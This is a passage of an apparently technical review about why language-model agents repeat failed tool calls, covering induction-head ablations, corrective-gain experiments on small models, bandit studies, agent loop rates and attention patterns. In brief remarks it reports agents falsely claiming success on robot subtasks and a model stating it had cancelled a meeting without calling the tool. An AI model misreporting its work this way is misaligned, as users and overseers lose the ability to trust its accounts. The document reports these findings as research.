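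They calculated the scores on a toy dataset of plants, sports and animals, then set the outputs of GPT-J's five highest-scoring heads to zero on the 14 real datasets. This reduced the accuracy gap between correct and permuted labels by 38.9% on average, which would shrink a 28-point gap, for instance, to about 17 points. Accuracy with correct labels fell by only 1.3 points on average. Removing five random heads barely improved accuracy with wrong labels and sometimes widened the gap.

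The five heads also promoted the wrong labels directly. On the toy dataset, they raised the permuted label's logit by an average of 6.5 more than the correct label's. Across 100 random sets of five heads, the average difference was −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.41.

This is good causal evidence that a few heads contributed to the copying of wrong labels in GPT-J. Removing them left most of the gap, though, and Halawi and colleagues note that they may have missed some of the components responsible. They add that setting a head's output to zero can push the model into a state it never normally enters. Removing the heads helped less consistently when only half the labels were wrong. In that setting, removing the five heads widened the gap by about 5% on a hate-speech dataset, while removing random heads narrowed it by about 7%.

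### Later tests with newer models

Halawi and colleagues tested the removal of selected false induction heads only in GPT-J. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, tested a related effect in six models with up to 8 billion parameters. In the main task, all eight examples had the label "cat", and the model had to label descriptions of dogs. No model was right more than 12% of the time, compared with 51% to 86% when the examples had balanced labels.

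Liu used the logit lens on Llama-3.2-1B and found that layers 9 to 11 favoured the correct answer almost every time, whichever labels the examples had. By layer 14, accuracy had fallen to zero when every label was "cat". This resembles the divergence that Halawi and colleagues found, but accuracy fell even with balanced labels, to 49%.

The results for individual heads were less similar. In Pythia-1B, Liu patched in the outputs of four heads from a run with balanced labels and recovered 87.6% of the lost probability of "dog". But zeroing the heads that most directly favoured "cat" didn't reduce the effect, and it lowered accuracy with balanced labels. A small set of false induction heads is therefore a poor explanation for the effect.

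Liu also replaced the labels with a mixture of five nonsense words. Across four models, the five words together received 42% to 67% of the probability, and "dog" received less than 0.2%. This is hard to explain as copying a single earlier label, and suggests that the models restricted their answers to the set of labels in the examples.

Gao and Gao also tested prompts with two meaningful labels swapped, so that animals were labelled "food" and foods "animal". They measured how strongly Qwen3 models preferred the label indicated by the examples over the one with the right meaning. The preference was −0.03 nats in the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 1.05 nats in the 8-billion-parameter model, so the larger model followed the swapped labels more. Many heads contributed at every model size. In the 4-billion-parameter model, removing any single reader head changed the answer very little in earlier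 tests with arbitrary labels, while removing twenty together reduced the preference for the correct label by 0.74 nats.

How much copying heads matter also depends on whether the model can answer without them. In appendix results from Crosbie and Shutova, disabling the top 3% of induction heads in Llama-3-8B lowered accuracy on sentiment classification by only 0.9 points when the labels had their usual meaning. When the labels had nothing to do with sentiment, accuracy fell by 23.5 points, compared with 1.5 points when random heads were disabled instead. Yin and Steinhardt found that function vector heads mattered more for such tasks as models grew, which is another reason to be cautious about applying the GPT-J result to larger models. The five heads in GPT-J matched the class of an input, not an exact token, so they may not belong to either group that Yin and Steinhardt compared.

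### Why a wrong label differs from a failed command

In "beet: sport", the input comes before the label, so by the time the model processes "sport", it can already have worked out that a beet is a vegetable. The vector at "sport" can therefore record that the label is wrong. Halawi and colleagues suggest that models encode this only after the critical layers, which would explain why the late heads matter. In the off-by-one sums that Ye and colleagues studied, the model also seems to record the discrepancy at the answer token.

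The five GPT-J heads therefore copied wrong labels from positions where evidence of the mistake was available. But the wrong labels followed a consistent pattern from which the model could infer the task, so these heads may not be a stronger example of copying without regard to correctness. Ye and colleagues interpret the permuted-label task as two steps, in which the model classifies the input and then applies the permutation. On that interpretation, the heads carried out the task that the examples demonstrated. Ye and colleagues also warn that removing such heads to make a model more truthful could damage useful abilities, since the heads they studied help with ciphers and base-8 arithmetic.

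A report that a deployment failed doesn't demonstrate a task in this way. It gives a reason not to follow the example, and it comes after the commands that an induction head would copy. The results for wrong labels are therefore weak evidence about how a model responds to failure. They do make it plausible that late heads can promote a continuation that earlier layers don't favour, possibly including `migrate`.

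Some mistakes in commands are more like wrong labels. If `test` shows three failures and the agent runs `migrate` anyway, the vector at `migrate` can already reflect that the step was unwise, and a copying head could use this when the same situation recurs. But if the tests pass and the service goes down ten minutes after `deploy`, the vector at `migrate` is the same as it would have been after a successful release.

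## Do models repeat a step they have just seen fail?

In *Feedback That Backfires* (August 2026), Gumaan put a failed command into the transcripts of six language models and measured how likely they were to write it again. Recording the failure made every model more likely, on average, to repeat the command, and recording a success had almost the same effect. Gumaan worked alone on a laptop without a graphics processor, and the models were tiny by 2026 standards, with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. A follow-up from October suggests that the result applies mainly to mistakes the model would not have made by itself.

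### Where the failures came from

Most of the tests used a simulated office with twelve tools for handling files, contacts, calendars and messages. Each item had a request, some calls that had already succeeded, and a correct next call. Gumaan broke the correct call in one of eight ways, for example by leaving out an argument or writing a date in the wrong format. The program then ran the broken call and returned an error message. All the models saw the same failures, so differences between models could not come from differences in the mistakes they were shown.

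Gumaan wrote the office's error messages, so their wording might have affected the results. In the second environment, the messages came from the Python interpreter. The task was to write a short function, and the failed attempt was a correct solution with one edit, such as a reversed comparison.

### Corrective gain

Let $C$ be the transcript before the attempt, $a$ the failed action and $o_{\text{fail}}$ the error message. The corrective gain is the fall in the action's log-probability once the transcript contains the action and its error:

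$$G=\log P(a\mid C)-\log P(a\mid C\oplus(a,o_{\text{fail}}))$$

The gain is positive if the record of failure made the action less likely, as we would hope, and negative if it made the action more likely.

Replacing the error with a neutral acknowledgement, $o_{\text{neutral}}$, splits the change into two terms:

$$\Delta_{\text{copy}}=\log P(a\mid C\oplus(a,o_{\text{neutral}}))-\log P(a\mid C)$$

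$$\Delta_{\text{meaning}}=\log P(a\mid C\oplus(a,o_{\text{fail}}))-\log P(a\mid C\oplus(a,o_{\text{neutral}}))$$

The two terms add up to $-G$ and separate the effect of the action's presence from the effect of reporting that it failed.

In one item, the correct call is `find_contact(name='Dana Bergmann')` and the broken one is `find_contact(contact_name='Dana Bergmann')`. Suppose a model gives the broken call these log-probabilities, which are invented but close to the averages in the study:

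| What the transcript contains | Log-probability of the broken call |
|---|---|
| No attempt | −18 |
| The call and "Call recorded." | −4 |
| The call and its error message | −2 |
| The call and a success message | −3 |

The gain is $-2-(-18)=16$ nats, which raises the probability of the call from about 1 in 66 million to 14%. A gain this large is possible only because the model was so unlikely to write the broken call before. The copying term accounts for 14 nats. The meaning term accounts for the other 2, so the error message makes repetition more likely than the neutral message does. The polarity contrast, which is the difference between failure and success, is +1. It is the same subtraction as $D$ in the deployment example.

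Gumaan didn't measure attention or remove any heads, so "copying" here describes only a change in behaviour.

### The results for single calls

The table gives the averages for the simulated office, in nats. The last column is the share of items on which the model would repeat the failed call token for token under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

| Model | Corrective gain | Copying term | Meaning term | Failure minus success | Exact repeats after failure |
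|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −23.9 | 21.7 | 2.2 | −0.5 | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | −18.6 | 16.1 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −13.9 | 9.9 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −21.5 | 18.3 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −12.4 | 9.4 | 3.3 | 0.2 | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −13.9 | 11.7 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 27% |

The average gain was −17.4 nats, or about −1 nat per token of the call, and the copying term accounted for 83% of the effect. The gain was negative on 90% to 100% of items, depending on the model.

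The closest test of whether models repeat a step regardless of its outcome is to compare repetition after a failure with repetition after a success. Only SmolLM2-135M was clearly less likely to repeat a call after a failure, and the difference was about a fortieth of its copying term. Three models were clearly more likely to repeat the call after a failure, and the other two showed no clear difference. One possible reason for the higher repetition after failure is that an error message often names the tool and the faulty argument again.

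Gumaan also calculated the probability of the failed call relative to a fixed set of four candidates, which were the failed call, the correct call and two other wrong calls:

$$p_{\text{rep}}(c)=\frac{P(a\mid c)}{\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}}P(b\mid c)}$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of candidates and $c$ is the transcript. The average rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after the failure. The models could also write many things outside the set, so this doesn't mean they would repeat the call 54% of the time. Exact repeats under greedy decoding rose from 0% to 19% on average, and almost all of them came from the three SmolLM2 models.

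Copying also made the correct call more likely, because the correct call usually shares most of its tokens with the failed one. The correct call's log-probability rose by 4.3 nats on average, much less than the failed call's.

In the programming environment, where Gumaan tested three models, the average gain was −73.6 nats. The actions there were much longer, and the gain per token was again about −1. Python's error messages made repetition slightly less likely, but copying had a much larger effect in the opposite direction. In SmolLM2-360M, for example, the meaning term was −0.7 nats, while the copying term was 71.0, about a hundred times as large.

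Within SmolLM2, the only family with more than one size, the gain moved closer to zero as the models grew. A line fitted to all six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time puts that point anywhere between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan argues against relying on it. Some larger models seem to have the opposite problem and don't repeat a call when they should. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) found that after a temporary fault, when repeating the call was the right thing to do, five of six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters did so at most 37% of the time.

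### What changes the effect

If the text of the call causes the repetition, changing that text should affect repetition more than changing the error message does. Gumaan tested this in SmolLM2-135M and Qwen2.5-0.5B. Each figure below is the average change in the failed call's log-probability relative to the ordinary record of the same failure.

| Change to the transcript | Effect in nats |
|---|---|
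| Shorter error message | −0.28 |
| Longer error message with a hint | −0.20 |
| Instruction not to repeat failed calls | +0.07 |
| Failure placed before the successful calls | −0.88 |
| Error message quotes the failed call | +0.71 |
| Same call fails twice | +3.33 |
| Same call fails three times | +4.03 |
| A different wrong call fails instead | −13.71 |
| A description of the failure replaces the call | −16.37 |
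| A bare note that an attempt failed replaces the call | −18.62 |

The first three effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The longer error message named the argument the model should have used, but even this didn't measurably reduce repetition.

Quoting the call puts a second copy of it in the transcript without adding information. The effect on repetition was 1.31 nats in SmolLM2-135M and 0.10 nats in Qwen2.5-0.5B, where it could be zero. A second failure, which adds both another copy of the call and another failure report, made repetition more likely in both models.

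Recording a different failed call in the transcript did not have the same effect. The scored call was 13.71 nats less likely than when the transcript contained that call itself. This difference probably understates how much the exact call matters, because the two wrong calls were variations on the same correct call and shared many tokens.

The description included the name of the failed tool and the reason for the failure, such as an unrecognised argument name, but left out the call. The bare note, which gave no reason, worked at least as well. The benefit therefore came from removing the call's text, not from a better explanation of the error. Across all six models, the description removed 76% of the negative gain and reduced exact repeats to 2% or less.

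Gumaan ran two further controls on the neutral message. "Call recorded." could sound mildly positive, so the first measured copying against the success message as well. The copying term was still between 11.0 and 24.5 nats. Error messages are also longer than neutral ones, so the second padded the neutral message to the same number of tokens. With padding, the average copying term was 16.6 nats instead of 14.5, and the meaning term was 2.4 instead of 2.8. These pairs have different totals, so they can't come from the same set of items, but there is no sign in either that length explains the copying term.

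### When the model chooses its own calls

Gumaan then ran Qwen2.5-0.5B on 24 office tasks with greedy decoding and a limit of six steps per task. In the table, exact repeats are the share of failed calls that exactly match an earlier failed call in the same run. A loop is a run that reaches the step limit after repeating a call.

| Treatment of failed calls | Tasks solved | Exact repeats | Runs ending in a loop |
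|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transcript | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Instruction not to repeat them | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Description replaces the call | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Call and error deleted | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Failed strings blocked | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Description and blocking together | 33% | 7% | 4% |

The software blocks failed calls as the model writes. If the output so far matches a failed call except for its last token, the software makes that token impossible. The model can still write other calls that begin the same way, which is important because the correct call is often one of them. Even with the description in place, the software sometimes had to block a failed call, so the model could evidently produce the same call again without a copy to read.

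The increase in repeats after deletion and the decrease after blocking are clear, but with only 24 tasks, the decreases from the instruction and from the description alone could be due to chance. Gumaan writes in the discussion that the description raised task success, but the measured rate fell from 42% to 33%.

### Why deleting the failure leads to more repeats

Deleting the failed call and its error restores the transcript that led to the call. Under greedy decoding, the same input always produces the same output, so the model makes the same call again. If the first of six steps succeeds and the second fails, the remaining four steps will all repeat the second, and four of the five failed calls, or 80%, will be repeats. The measured rate of 80% is therefore about as high as the test allows.

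This result seems to conflict with the usual argument for deleting failed attempts. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) models a task as a chain of steps, each of which fails at a base rate. If a failed attempt stays in the context, each step's failure rate rises on the next attempt. With four steps, a base rate of 10% and a raised rate of 20%, a retry succeeds 66% of the time if the failed attempt is deleted and 41% if it is kept. But this assumes that a retry after deletion has a fresh chance of success. Under greedy decoding, the model repeats the same call and fails again unless something outside the transcript has changed, such as a network fault clearing. With random sampling, the model might choose a different call, so deletion could help.

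### Why fewer repeats did not mean more success

Blocking failed strings cut exact repeats from 31% to 8%, but the share of tasks solved stayed at 42%. In one task, Qwen2.5-0.5B had to convert 88 kilometres to miles and save the result. The conversion worked, but the model then wrote `str(54.6806)` as the file's content, which the tool rejected. With the standard transcript, it made the same faulty call five times. With blocking, it made a new call each time by adding pieces of the error message as an extra argument, but it never corrected the original mistake. Gumaan chose this task because it had the most repeats, so it isn't typical.

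Many failures also had nothing to do with repetition. In 18% of its actions, the model wrote prose where the program required a tool call, for instance saying it had cancelled a meeting when it had not called the tool. Another 5% of actions were calls cut off by a 32-token limit.

The instruction not to repeat showed the opposite pattern. It raised success to 58%, an increase unlikely to be chance, but did not clearly reduce repetition. The model also wrote fewer tokens per run, 47 instead of 67. Gumaan doesn't offer a firm explanation, but the instruction may have made the model more careful in general. Task success is a poor measure of copying, since each can change without the other.

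### Mistakes the model was likely to make anyway

Adding a failed call to the transcript made that call more likely, but deleting one also led to more repeats. These results seem to conflict because the failures came from different sources. The first experiment used broken calls that no model would have written under greedy decoding, while the failed calls in the free runs were ones the model had just chosen itself.

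*Feedback That Backfires in Games* (Gumaan, 2026) examined this difference using the puzzle game Sokoban and the board games Connect Four and Othello. It tested eight models in the same size range, including the original six. When the failures were mostly altered versions of correct moves, the gain was −1.38 nats per token. The copying term was 1.34, and the meaning term was 0.04, which could be zero. But only four of the eight models had a clearly negative gain, and Llama-3.2-1B had a positive one. The effect was clear only for illegal moves. For legal moves that lost the game or made the puzzle unsolvable, the average gain could have been zero.

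The average gain was +1.34 nats per token for failing moves that ranked among a model's top three choices. The record of failure made these moves less likely, but greedy decoding still chose 32% of them, down from 66% before the attempt. The next table groups the moves by how likely they were before the attempt and shows how often greedy decoding would choose them.

| Initial probability of the move | Before the attempt | After a record containing the move | After a description without the move |
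|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 0% | 22% | 0% |
| Above 30% | 91% | 38% | 60% |

Writing the move into the transcript brought likely and unlikely moves closer in probability. Two moves that differed by 5 nats per token before the attempt differed by about 0.9 afterwards on average. The difference was about 1.2 nats after a neutral record of the move, and about 3.75 after a description of the failure that omitted the move. This suggests that much of the fall in likely mistakes' probability would have occurred without any report of failure.

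Gumaan had not planned this analysis. Any unrelated change to the transcript would probably weaken the model's original preferences a little, so comparing records with and without the move is more informative than the flattening alone. This comparison implies that the August figures mostly measure repetition that the transcript induced, and are a weaker guide to how often agents repeat their own errors. Nobody has yet repeated the analysis with tool calls.

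A head that only promotes earlier text would explain the rise for unlikely moves but not the fall for likely ones. Copy suppression could explain the fall, since the head that McDougall and colleagues studied suppresses a token when the model already predicts it and it appears in the context. Promoting and suppressing heads together might therefore produce both effects. This is a conjecture, because the games study didn't measure attention heads either.

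The games study found the effect before instruction tuning. In the base version of OLMo 2 1B, which had only learned to predict text, the gain was −0.52 nats per token and the copying term was 0.49. After a later stage that trained the model to prefer better answers over worse ones, the gain was −0.12, which is consistent with zero. Copying that arises in pretraining fits an explanation based on induction heads, but the evidence comes from one series of models at one size.

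In free play, 72% of the failed moves by two of the models repeated an earlier failed move when the transcript was standard. This rose to 94% when the program deleted failures from the transcript. Both models played very badly, and 81% of all their moves were rejected. Blocking failed moves almost eliminated exact repeats, but the models mostly replaced them with other illegal moves.

### From one call to a whole workflow

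These experiments measure whether a model repeats a single action right after it fails. In the deployment example, this would mean running `deploy` again straight after the service went down. Gumaan did not test whether a model repeats the whole workflow, which would mean returning to `pull` and issuing all four commands again, three of which had worked. In that case, the transcript contains several reports of success and one of failure, and the model has to connect the failure with the earlier commands.

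The controls provide some indirect evidence. Moving the failed call before the successful ones made little difference, so the effect doesn't depend on the failure coming last in the transcript. But those transcripts were short, and the model still had to choose the same next call.

The broken calls also appeared in the model's own turns, so the results apply most directly to an agent's own history.

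## Does the repetition persist in larger and newer models?

The largest model in Gumaan's experiments had 1.7 billion parameters. Studies of larger and newer models still find plenty of repetition, including agents that make identical tool calls in nearly half of their tasks. Copying is a less convincing explanation for this repetition, because larger models seem to respond more to outcomes, and many of their loops begin when the agent loses part of its history.

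### Frequency bias and greed

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) separated two reasons for repeating an action. They used a bandit problem, in which the model repeatedly chooses one of ten buttons, each with its own unknown average reward. The prompt lists every earlier choice and its reward. They generated histories of 2 to 10 random choices, repeated the last choice up to 100 times, and measured how likely the model was to choose each button next.

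If $N(a)$ is the number of times button $a$ appears in the history and $R(a)$ is its reward so far, two simple rules for choosing the next button are

$$a_{\text{frequent}}=\arg\max_a N(a),\qquad a_{\text{greedy}}=\arg\max_{a:\,N(a)>0}R(a)$$

Suppose the history contains 50 presses of the green button, with an average reward of 0.1, and one press of the red button, with a reward of 0.9. The first rule picks green and the second picks red. If we swap the rewards, both rules pick green. A model that follows the first rule is outcome-insensitive, since rewards don't affect its choice. A greedy model, which follows the second rule, may repeat itself just as often, but only while the repeated action has the highest average reward in the history.

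Gemma2 2B, a small open model from Google, chose the most frequent button 96% of the time. The 27-billion-parameter version did so 14% of the time, not far above the 10% expected from random guessing, and mostly made the greedy choice, the best button so far. Schmied and colleagues counted a choice as greedy when the button was both the most frequent and the best so far, so the 96% includes only choices where the history contained a better button.

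We would expect an induction head to produce frequency bias. If a history contains six choices and then repeats the last one 50 times, the repeated button follows the label "Action=" at least 51 times out of 56. A head that attended equally to all 56 successors would give that button at least 91% of its attention. In the larger model, however, the probabilities for the next action were spread more evenly as the repetitions increased. Something in the model may counteract the copying, but Schmied and colleagues measured only action probabilities, not what any head did.

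The test has other limits as evidence about failed workflows. All the repetitions came at the end of the history, so the most frequent button was also the most recent. A low reward is also a milder signal than an error message. The researchers could have measured sensitivity to outcomes directly by keeping each history fixed and changing only the reward for the repeated button, but they did not.

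When models chose their own buttons, greedy selection also produced a lot of repetition. Over 50 steps, Gemma2 27B tried only about 65% of the ten buttons, and models generally stopped trying new ones after about ten steps. In a log, this could easily look like copying, because a greedy model keeps pressing the best button so far, which soon becomes the most frequent one too.

Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2B model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for what its choices earned. In histories with up to ten repetitions, the share of choices going to the most frequent button fell from 70% to 35%, but it remained high when there were many repetitions. The researchers suggest that frequency bias comes from supervised pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate text.

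Training models on outcome rewards can also make them greedier. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on similar problems. The trained models earned more on average, often by making greedier choices, but were more prone to stop exploring too early. The prompts gave only the number of presses and the average reward for each button, so this greed could not have come from copying a sequence of actions.

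### A correct calculation followed by the wrong action

A model can also work out what to do and then do something else. Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma2 27B to follow a standard rule that adds a bonus for buttons it has rarely tried. In the version the model wrote out, each button's value is

$$U(a)=\bar R(a)+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N(a)}}$$

where $\bar R(a)$ is the button's average reward and $t$ is the number of the current step. An untried button has an infinite value, so the rule tries every button before repeating any.

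The model identified the button with the highest value in 87% of its written calculations. After these correct calculations, it chose the greedy button 58% of the time and the one the rule called for 21% of the time. (The paper's introduction puts the first figure at 64%.)

Schmied and colleagues published a response in which the model had pressed green seven times, blue four times and the other buttons never. It correctly gave the untried buttons infinite values, but then wrote that green had the highest value and pressed green. The mistake was already in the text before the action. Green was both the greedy choice and the most frequent one, so this example doesn't show whether greedy selection or copying was responsible. It does show that an agent could write that a deployment failed, work out that it should roll back, and still issue `deploy`.

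### Loops in recent agents

In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen, Llama and Gemini agents can get into loops, meaning that they repeat a tool call with the same arguments and get exactly the same result. Successful calls also count, such as a search that returns the same item again. Most of their tests used CodeGym, which turns programming problems into long sequences of tool calls.

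When the program replaced older steps with a summary to save space, runs that contained a loop failed more often in all six models compared:

| Model | Failure rate with a loop | Failure rate without a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.8% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 61.1% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 51.3% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 41.4% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.6% | 11.7% |

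This doesn't show that loops cause the failures. Harder tasks probably produce more loops and more failures, and runs that are going badly tend to last longer, which gives the agent more chances to repeat a call.

### Loops from lost history and loops from copying

Copying can explain a repeated call only if the call is still in the context. An agent may also repeat a call because the context no longer contains it. Summarizing the history raised the share of Qwen3-8B runs with a loop from 29.0% to 57.3%, and summarizing it sooner raised the share to 64.7%. Summarizing also made loops 2.9 times as common in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

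To test whether lost history caused the repetition, Chen and colleagues took 300 points at which Qwen3-8B was about to act. They either kept or deleted the record of its most recent completed call, then sampled the next action eight times. The agent repeated the call 3.3% of the time with the record present and 48.8% of the time without it. In this test, keeping the record made repetition much less likely, whereas copying alone would have made it more likely.

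They also tried different kinds of record at 150 points where the agent had looped:

| What the context contained | How often the agent repeated the call |
|---|---|
| The exact call and its result | 15.3% |
| A one-line statement of the call and its result | 17.6% |
| The same statement inside the summary | 16.5% |
| The result, without saying that the agent had made the call | 18.9% |
| No record | 43.3% |

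The exact call produced slightly fewer of these repeats than the bare result, whereas it should have produced more if literal copying were the cause. Whether agents had the result made a much larger difference, which suggests that they often repeated a call because they still needed the information.

These results don't contradict Gumaan's finding that a recorded failure encourages repetition, because that finding came from mistakes the models would not have made themselves, while Qwen3-8B had chosen its own calls.

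Lost history doesn't explain every loop. Qwen3-8B still looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history, and in 25.2% of the summarized runs it repeated a call that was still in the context word for word. Copying might explain these cases, but the agent might also have made the same decision again because nothing had changed. In one run, it had to find unvisited servers on a grid and mark each one as visited. It kept searching without marking the server it had found, so the search kept returning the same one. Searching for an unvisited server was a plausible next step every time, even without an earlier search to copy.

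Adding a record of past calls to the summary gave mixed results. With a list of every executed call, Qwen3-8B looped in 52.0% of runs, compared with 57.3% for the standard summary. A similar list raised the loop rate of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from 47.1% to 64.4%. We would expect the Gemini result if the list gave the model more text to copy, but Qwen3-8B looped less often with the list. Neither experiment separated the effect of the extra copies from the effects of other changes to the summary.

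### What training changed

DeLoop is also the name of a training method that treats each looping call as a bad example and the first later action that breaks the loop as a good one, then trains the model to prefer the good one in the same context. The examples come from the agent's own runs, so training doesn't require knowing whether the task succeeded.

| Model | Runs with a loop, before and after | Tasks solved, before and after |
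|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% |

The 8B model solved few extra tasks, but its average steps per task fell from 15.00 to 4.67. Training on the good examples alone was less effective and left loops in 37.7% of runs, so contrasting them with the looping call helped.

On the 150 looping points, training reduced repeats from 15.3% to 3.4% when the exact record was present, and from 43.3% to 15.0% when it was missing. Weaker copying can't explain the second drop, because there was no record to copy, so training must also have made the model less inclined to choose the call. Training reduced some kinds of repetition more than others. Among the repeated calls that remained, the share that returned new information rose from 29.9% to 69.8%.

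Blocking repeated calls did not make Qwen3-8B less likely to attempt them. When the program refused a repeat and returned the earlier result instead, the untrained agent tried to repeat a call in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without blocking. After training, the share fell to 13.6%.

### Repeating a call after an error

*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that answered questions by querying databases or searching Wikipedia. Some chose one call at a time, with all earlier calls and results as input, so lost history is a less likely cause of their loops. Others wrote a complete plan first and revised it only when a call failed. The table gives the share of questions on which an agent repeated a call with the same arguments. GrailQA uses a database and HotpotQA uses Wikipedia.

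| Model | GrailQA, one call at a time | GrailQA, full plan | HotpotQA, one call at a time | HotpotQA, full plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 3.0% | 0.3% | 39.5% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.2% | 2.6% | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 29.3% | 1.9% | 45.5% | 5.9% |

Gemini-3-Flash also repeated calls on 35.8% of questions in another database test. When Otani and colleagues limited the Wikipedia search to one document, which made searches fail more often, the model's repetition rate on HotpotQA rose to 66.9% with one call at a time and 13.9% with a full plan. They report that it often repeated a failed call immediately, despite the error message. The percentages include all repeated calls, so we can't tell from them how many repeats followed a failure.

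Model size doesn't explain the pattern of repetition. Qwen3-235B rarely repeated a call, while the two models that Otani and colleagues classify as reasoning models had the highest rates. All four models could have copied earlier calls, so an explanation based on copying would need to account for why only two of them did so often.

The reasoning models may have worked out the next step afresh and reached the same answer. In a published example, Gemini-3-Flash tried three differently worded searches about a film director, and all three failed. In the visible part of its reasoning, the model then described the search as just beginning, and it repeated the third query exactly. That fits a model reconsidering the original question without taking the errors into account, but the model could also have copied the query, since its exact wording was in the context.

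The lower rates with a full plan are another problem for a simple copying explanation. When an agent revised its plan, its input also contained the failed call, so it had the same text to copy. Otani and colleagues suggest that writing all the remaining steps encourages the model to change its strategy, and that replanning only after failures gives it fewer chances to retry the same thing. Having fewer chances could lower the rate even if the model copied just as much in each choice.

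### What demonstrations do for newer agents

An agent that learns well from earlier attempts should follow the successful ones and avoid the mistakes in the failed ones. In *Contextual Experience Replay for Self-Improvement of Language Agents*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o turn earlier attempts at web tasks into short notes about useful pages and procedures, then gave the agent relevant notes on later tasks. The agent solved 31.4% of 812 tasks with notes from all attempts and 33.5% with notes from successful attempts only. A similar agent without notes solved 24.3%, though it may also have received screenshots.

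Liu and colleagues suggest that failed attempts supplied misleading sequences of actions. The difference is only 2.1 percentage points, so it could be due to chance. The standard method also did not require correct success labels, so the agent might have followed a bad procedure because it was not marked as a failure. The notes were generalized instructions, so following them would involve less literal copying than repeating commands from a transcript.

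The strongest results for a single demonstration come from *RoboARCade* (Sharma, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents control simulated robot arms. On five tasks with ten trials each, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 53.5% without a demonstration and 73.0% after reading one complete successful episode of the same task, including the tool calls and images. Sharma and colleagues randomized the objects' starting positions, so copying the demonstration's coordinates would often have failed. In one trial, Astra reused the demonstrated procedure but rotated the gripper to match a plate that was at a different angle.

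Astra, a frontier model, could also turn a record of failure into a better procedure, though the sample was very small. After it failed all five trials of one task, Sharma and colleagues had it write instructions based on those failures. New sessions with these instructions scored 60%, and after Astra revised the instructions using the graded results, it succeeded in all five further trials. The new sessions received the instructions instead of the failed transcripts, so there was little of the original commands to copy.

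Other models in the benchmark recovered less well. After GPT-5.6 Sol took a wrong approach to a subtask, its next try was wrong in the same general way 76% of the time, and it recovered 2% of the time. A "wrong approach" means an unsuitable grasp or plan of movement, so the 76% doesn't measure how often the model repeated the same commands.

None of these studies gives a frontier model the same workflow twice, changing only the reported outcome. RoboARCade comes close, but it has no condition in which the agent reads a failed episode in full. Astra's improvement from 53.5% to 73.0% shows that it benefits from a successful example, but it doesn't show that Astra would have rejected the same example if it had been labeled a failure in the transcript.

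RoboARCade also shows that reported outcomes can be wrong. Agents wrongly claimed success on between 24% and 39% of the subtasks they attempted, and Astra had the lowest rate. If such a claim stays in the transcript, even a model that responds perfectly to reported outcomes can repeat a faulty procedure. An observer who knew that the procedure had failed could easily conclude that the model was ignoring outcomes.

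## What has been measured inside models while they act as agents?

Task scores and loop rates can't show which parts of a model make an agent repeat itself. Some researchers have therefore recorded where models attend during long tasks, and found that they attend to matching positions in their own earlier replies, as they might if they were copying. Others have edited a model's activations just before it acts, and found a vector that controls whether it calls a tool at all. Neither line of work has tested how disabling induction heads affects an agent's repetition.

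### Attention along the diagonal

Wan and colleagues found that agents attend more to their own replies as the history grows. They also found that the $i$-th token of a new reply tends to attend to tokens near the $i$-th position of earlier replies. On a chart of attention weights, this appears as a diagonal stripe through each earlier reply. They call an agent's tendency to imitate its own replies conversational inertia, and they use diagonal attention as an indicator of it.

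To measure diagonal attention, they ran the model once over a transcript, took the attention weights from the final layer and averaged them over all heads. For each token of the new reply, they added up the weights within five tokens of the same position in every earlier reply, then averaged over the tokens of the new reply:

$$A_{\text{diag}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{k}\sum_{|j-i|\le 5}\bar a_{i,(k,j)}$$

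where $T$ is the length of the new reply and $\bar a_{i,(k,j)}$ is the averaged weight from its $i$-th token to the $j$-th token of earlier reply $k$.

Across eight environments, the diagonal received 2.05% of all attention in Qwen3-8B and 1.54% in Llama-3.1-8B. Earlier replies as a whole received 9.0% and 7.1%, so a little over a fifth of the attention to them fell on the diagonal. The diagonal band covers up to 11 tokens of each reply, so if replies were about 50 tokens long, evenly spread attention would produce about the same share. The stripes in the published charts suggest that attention does concentrate on the diagonal, but these averages alone don't show that it does.

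### What happens when the history is shorter

The environments included a maze, household chores, online shopping, crafting and several puzzles. Wan and colleagues compared agents that kept their full history with agents that kept only the last six rounds, where a round is an observation and a reply. A third group let the history grow but cut it back to the latest round whenever it reached twelve rounds. A fourth group did the same but added a written summary of what was removed. The table gives average scores out of 100.

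| Model | Full history | Last six rounds | Periodic clearing | Clearing with a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 | 68.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 | 57.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 | 67.5 |

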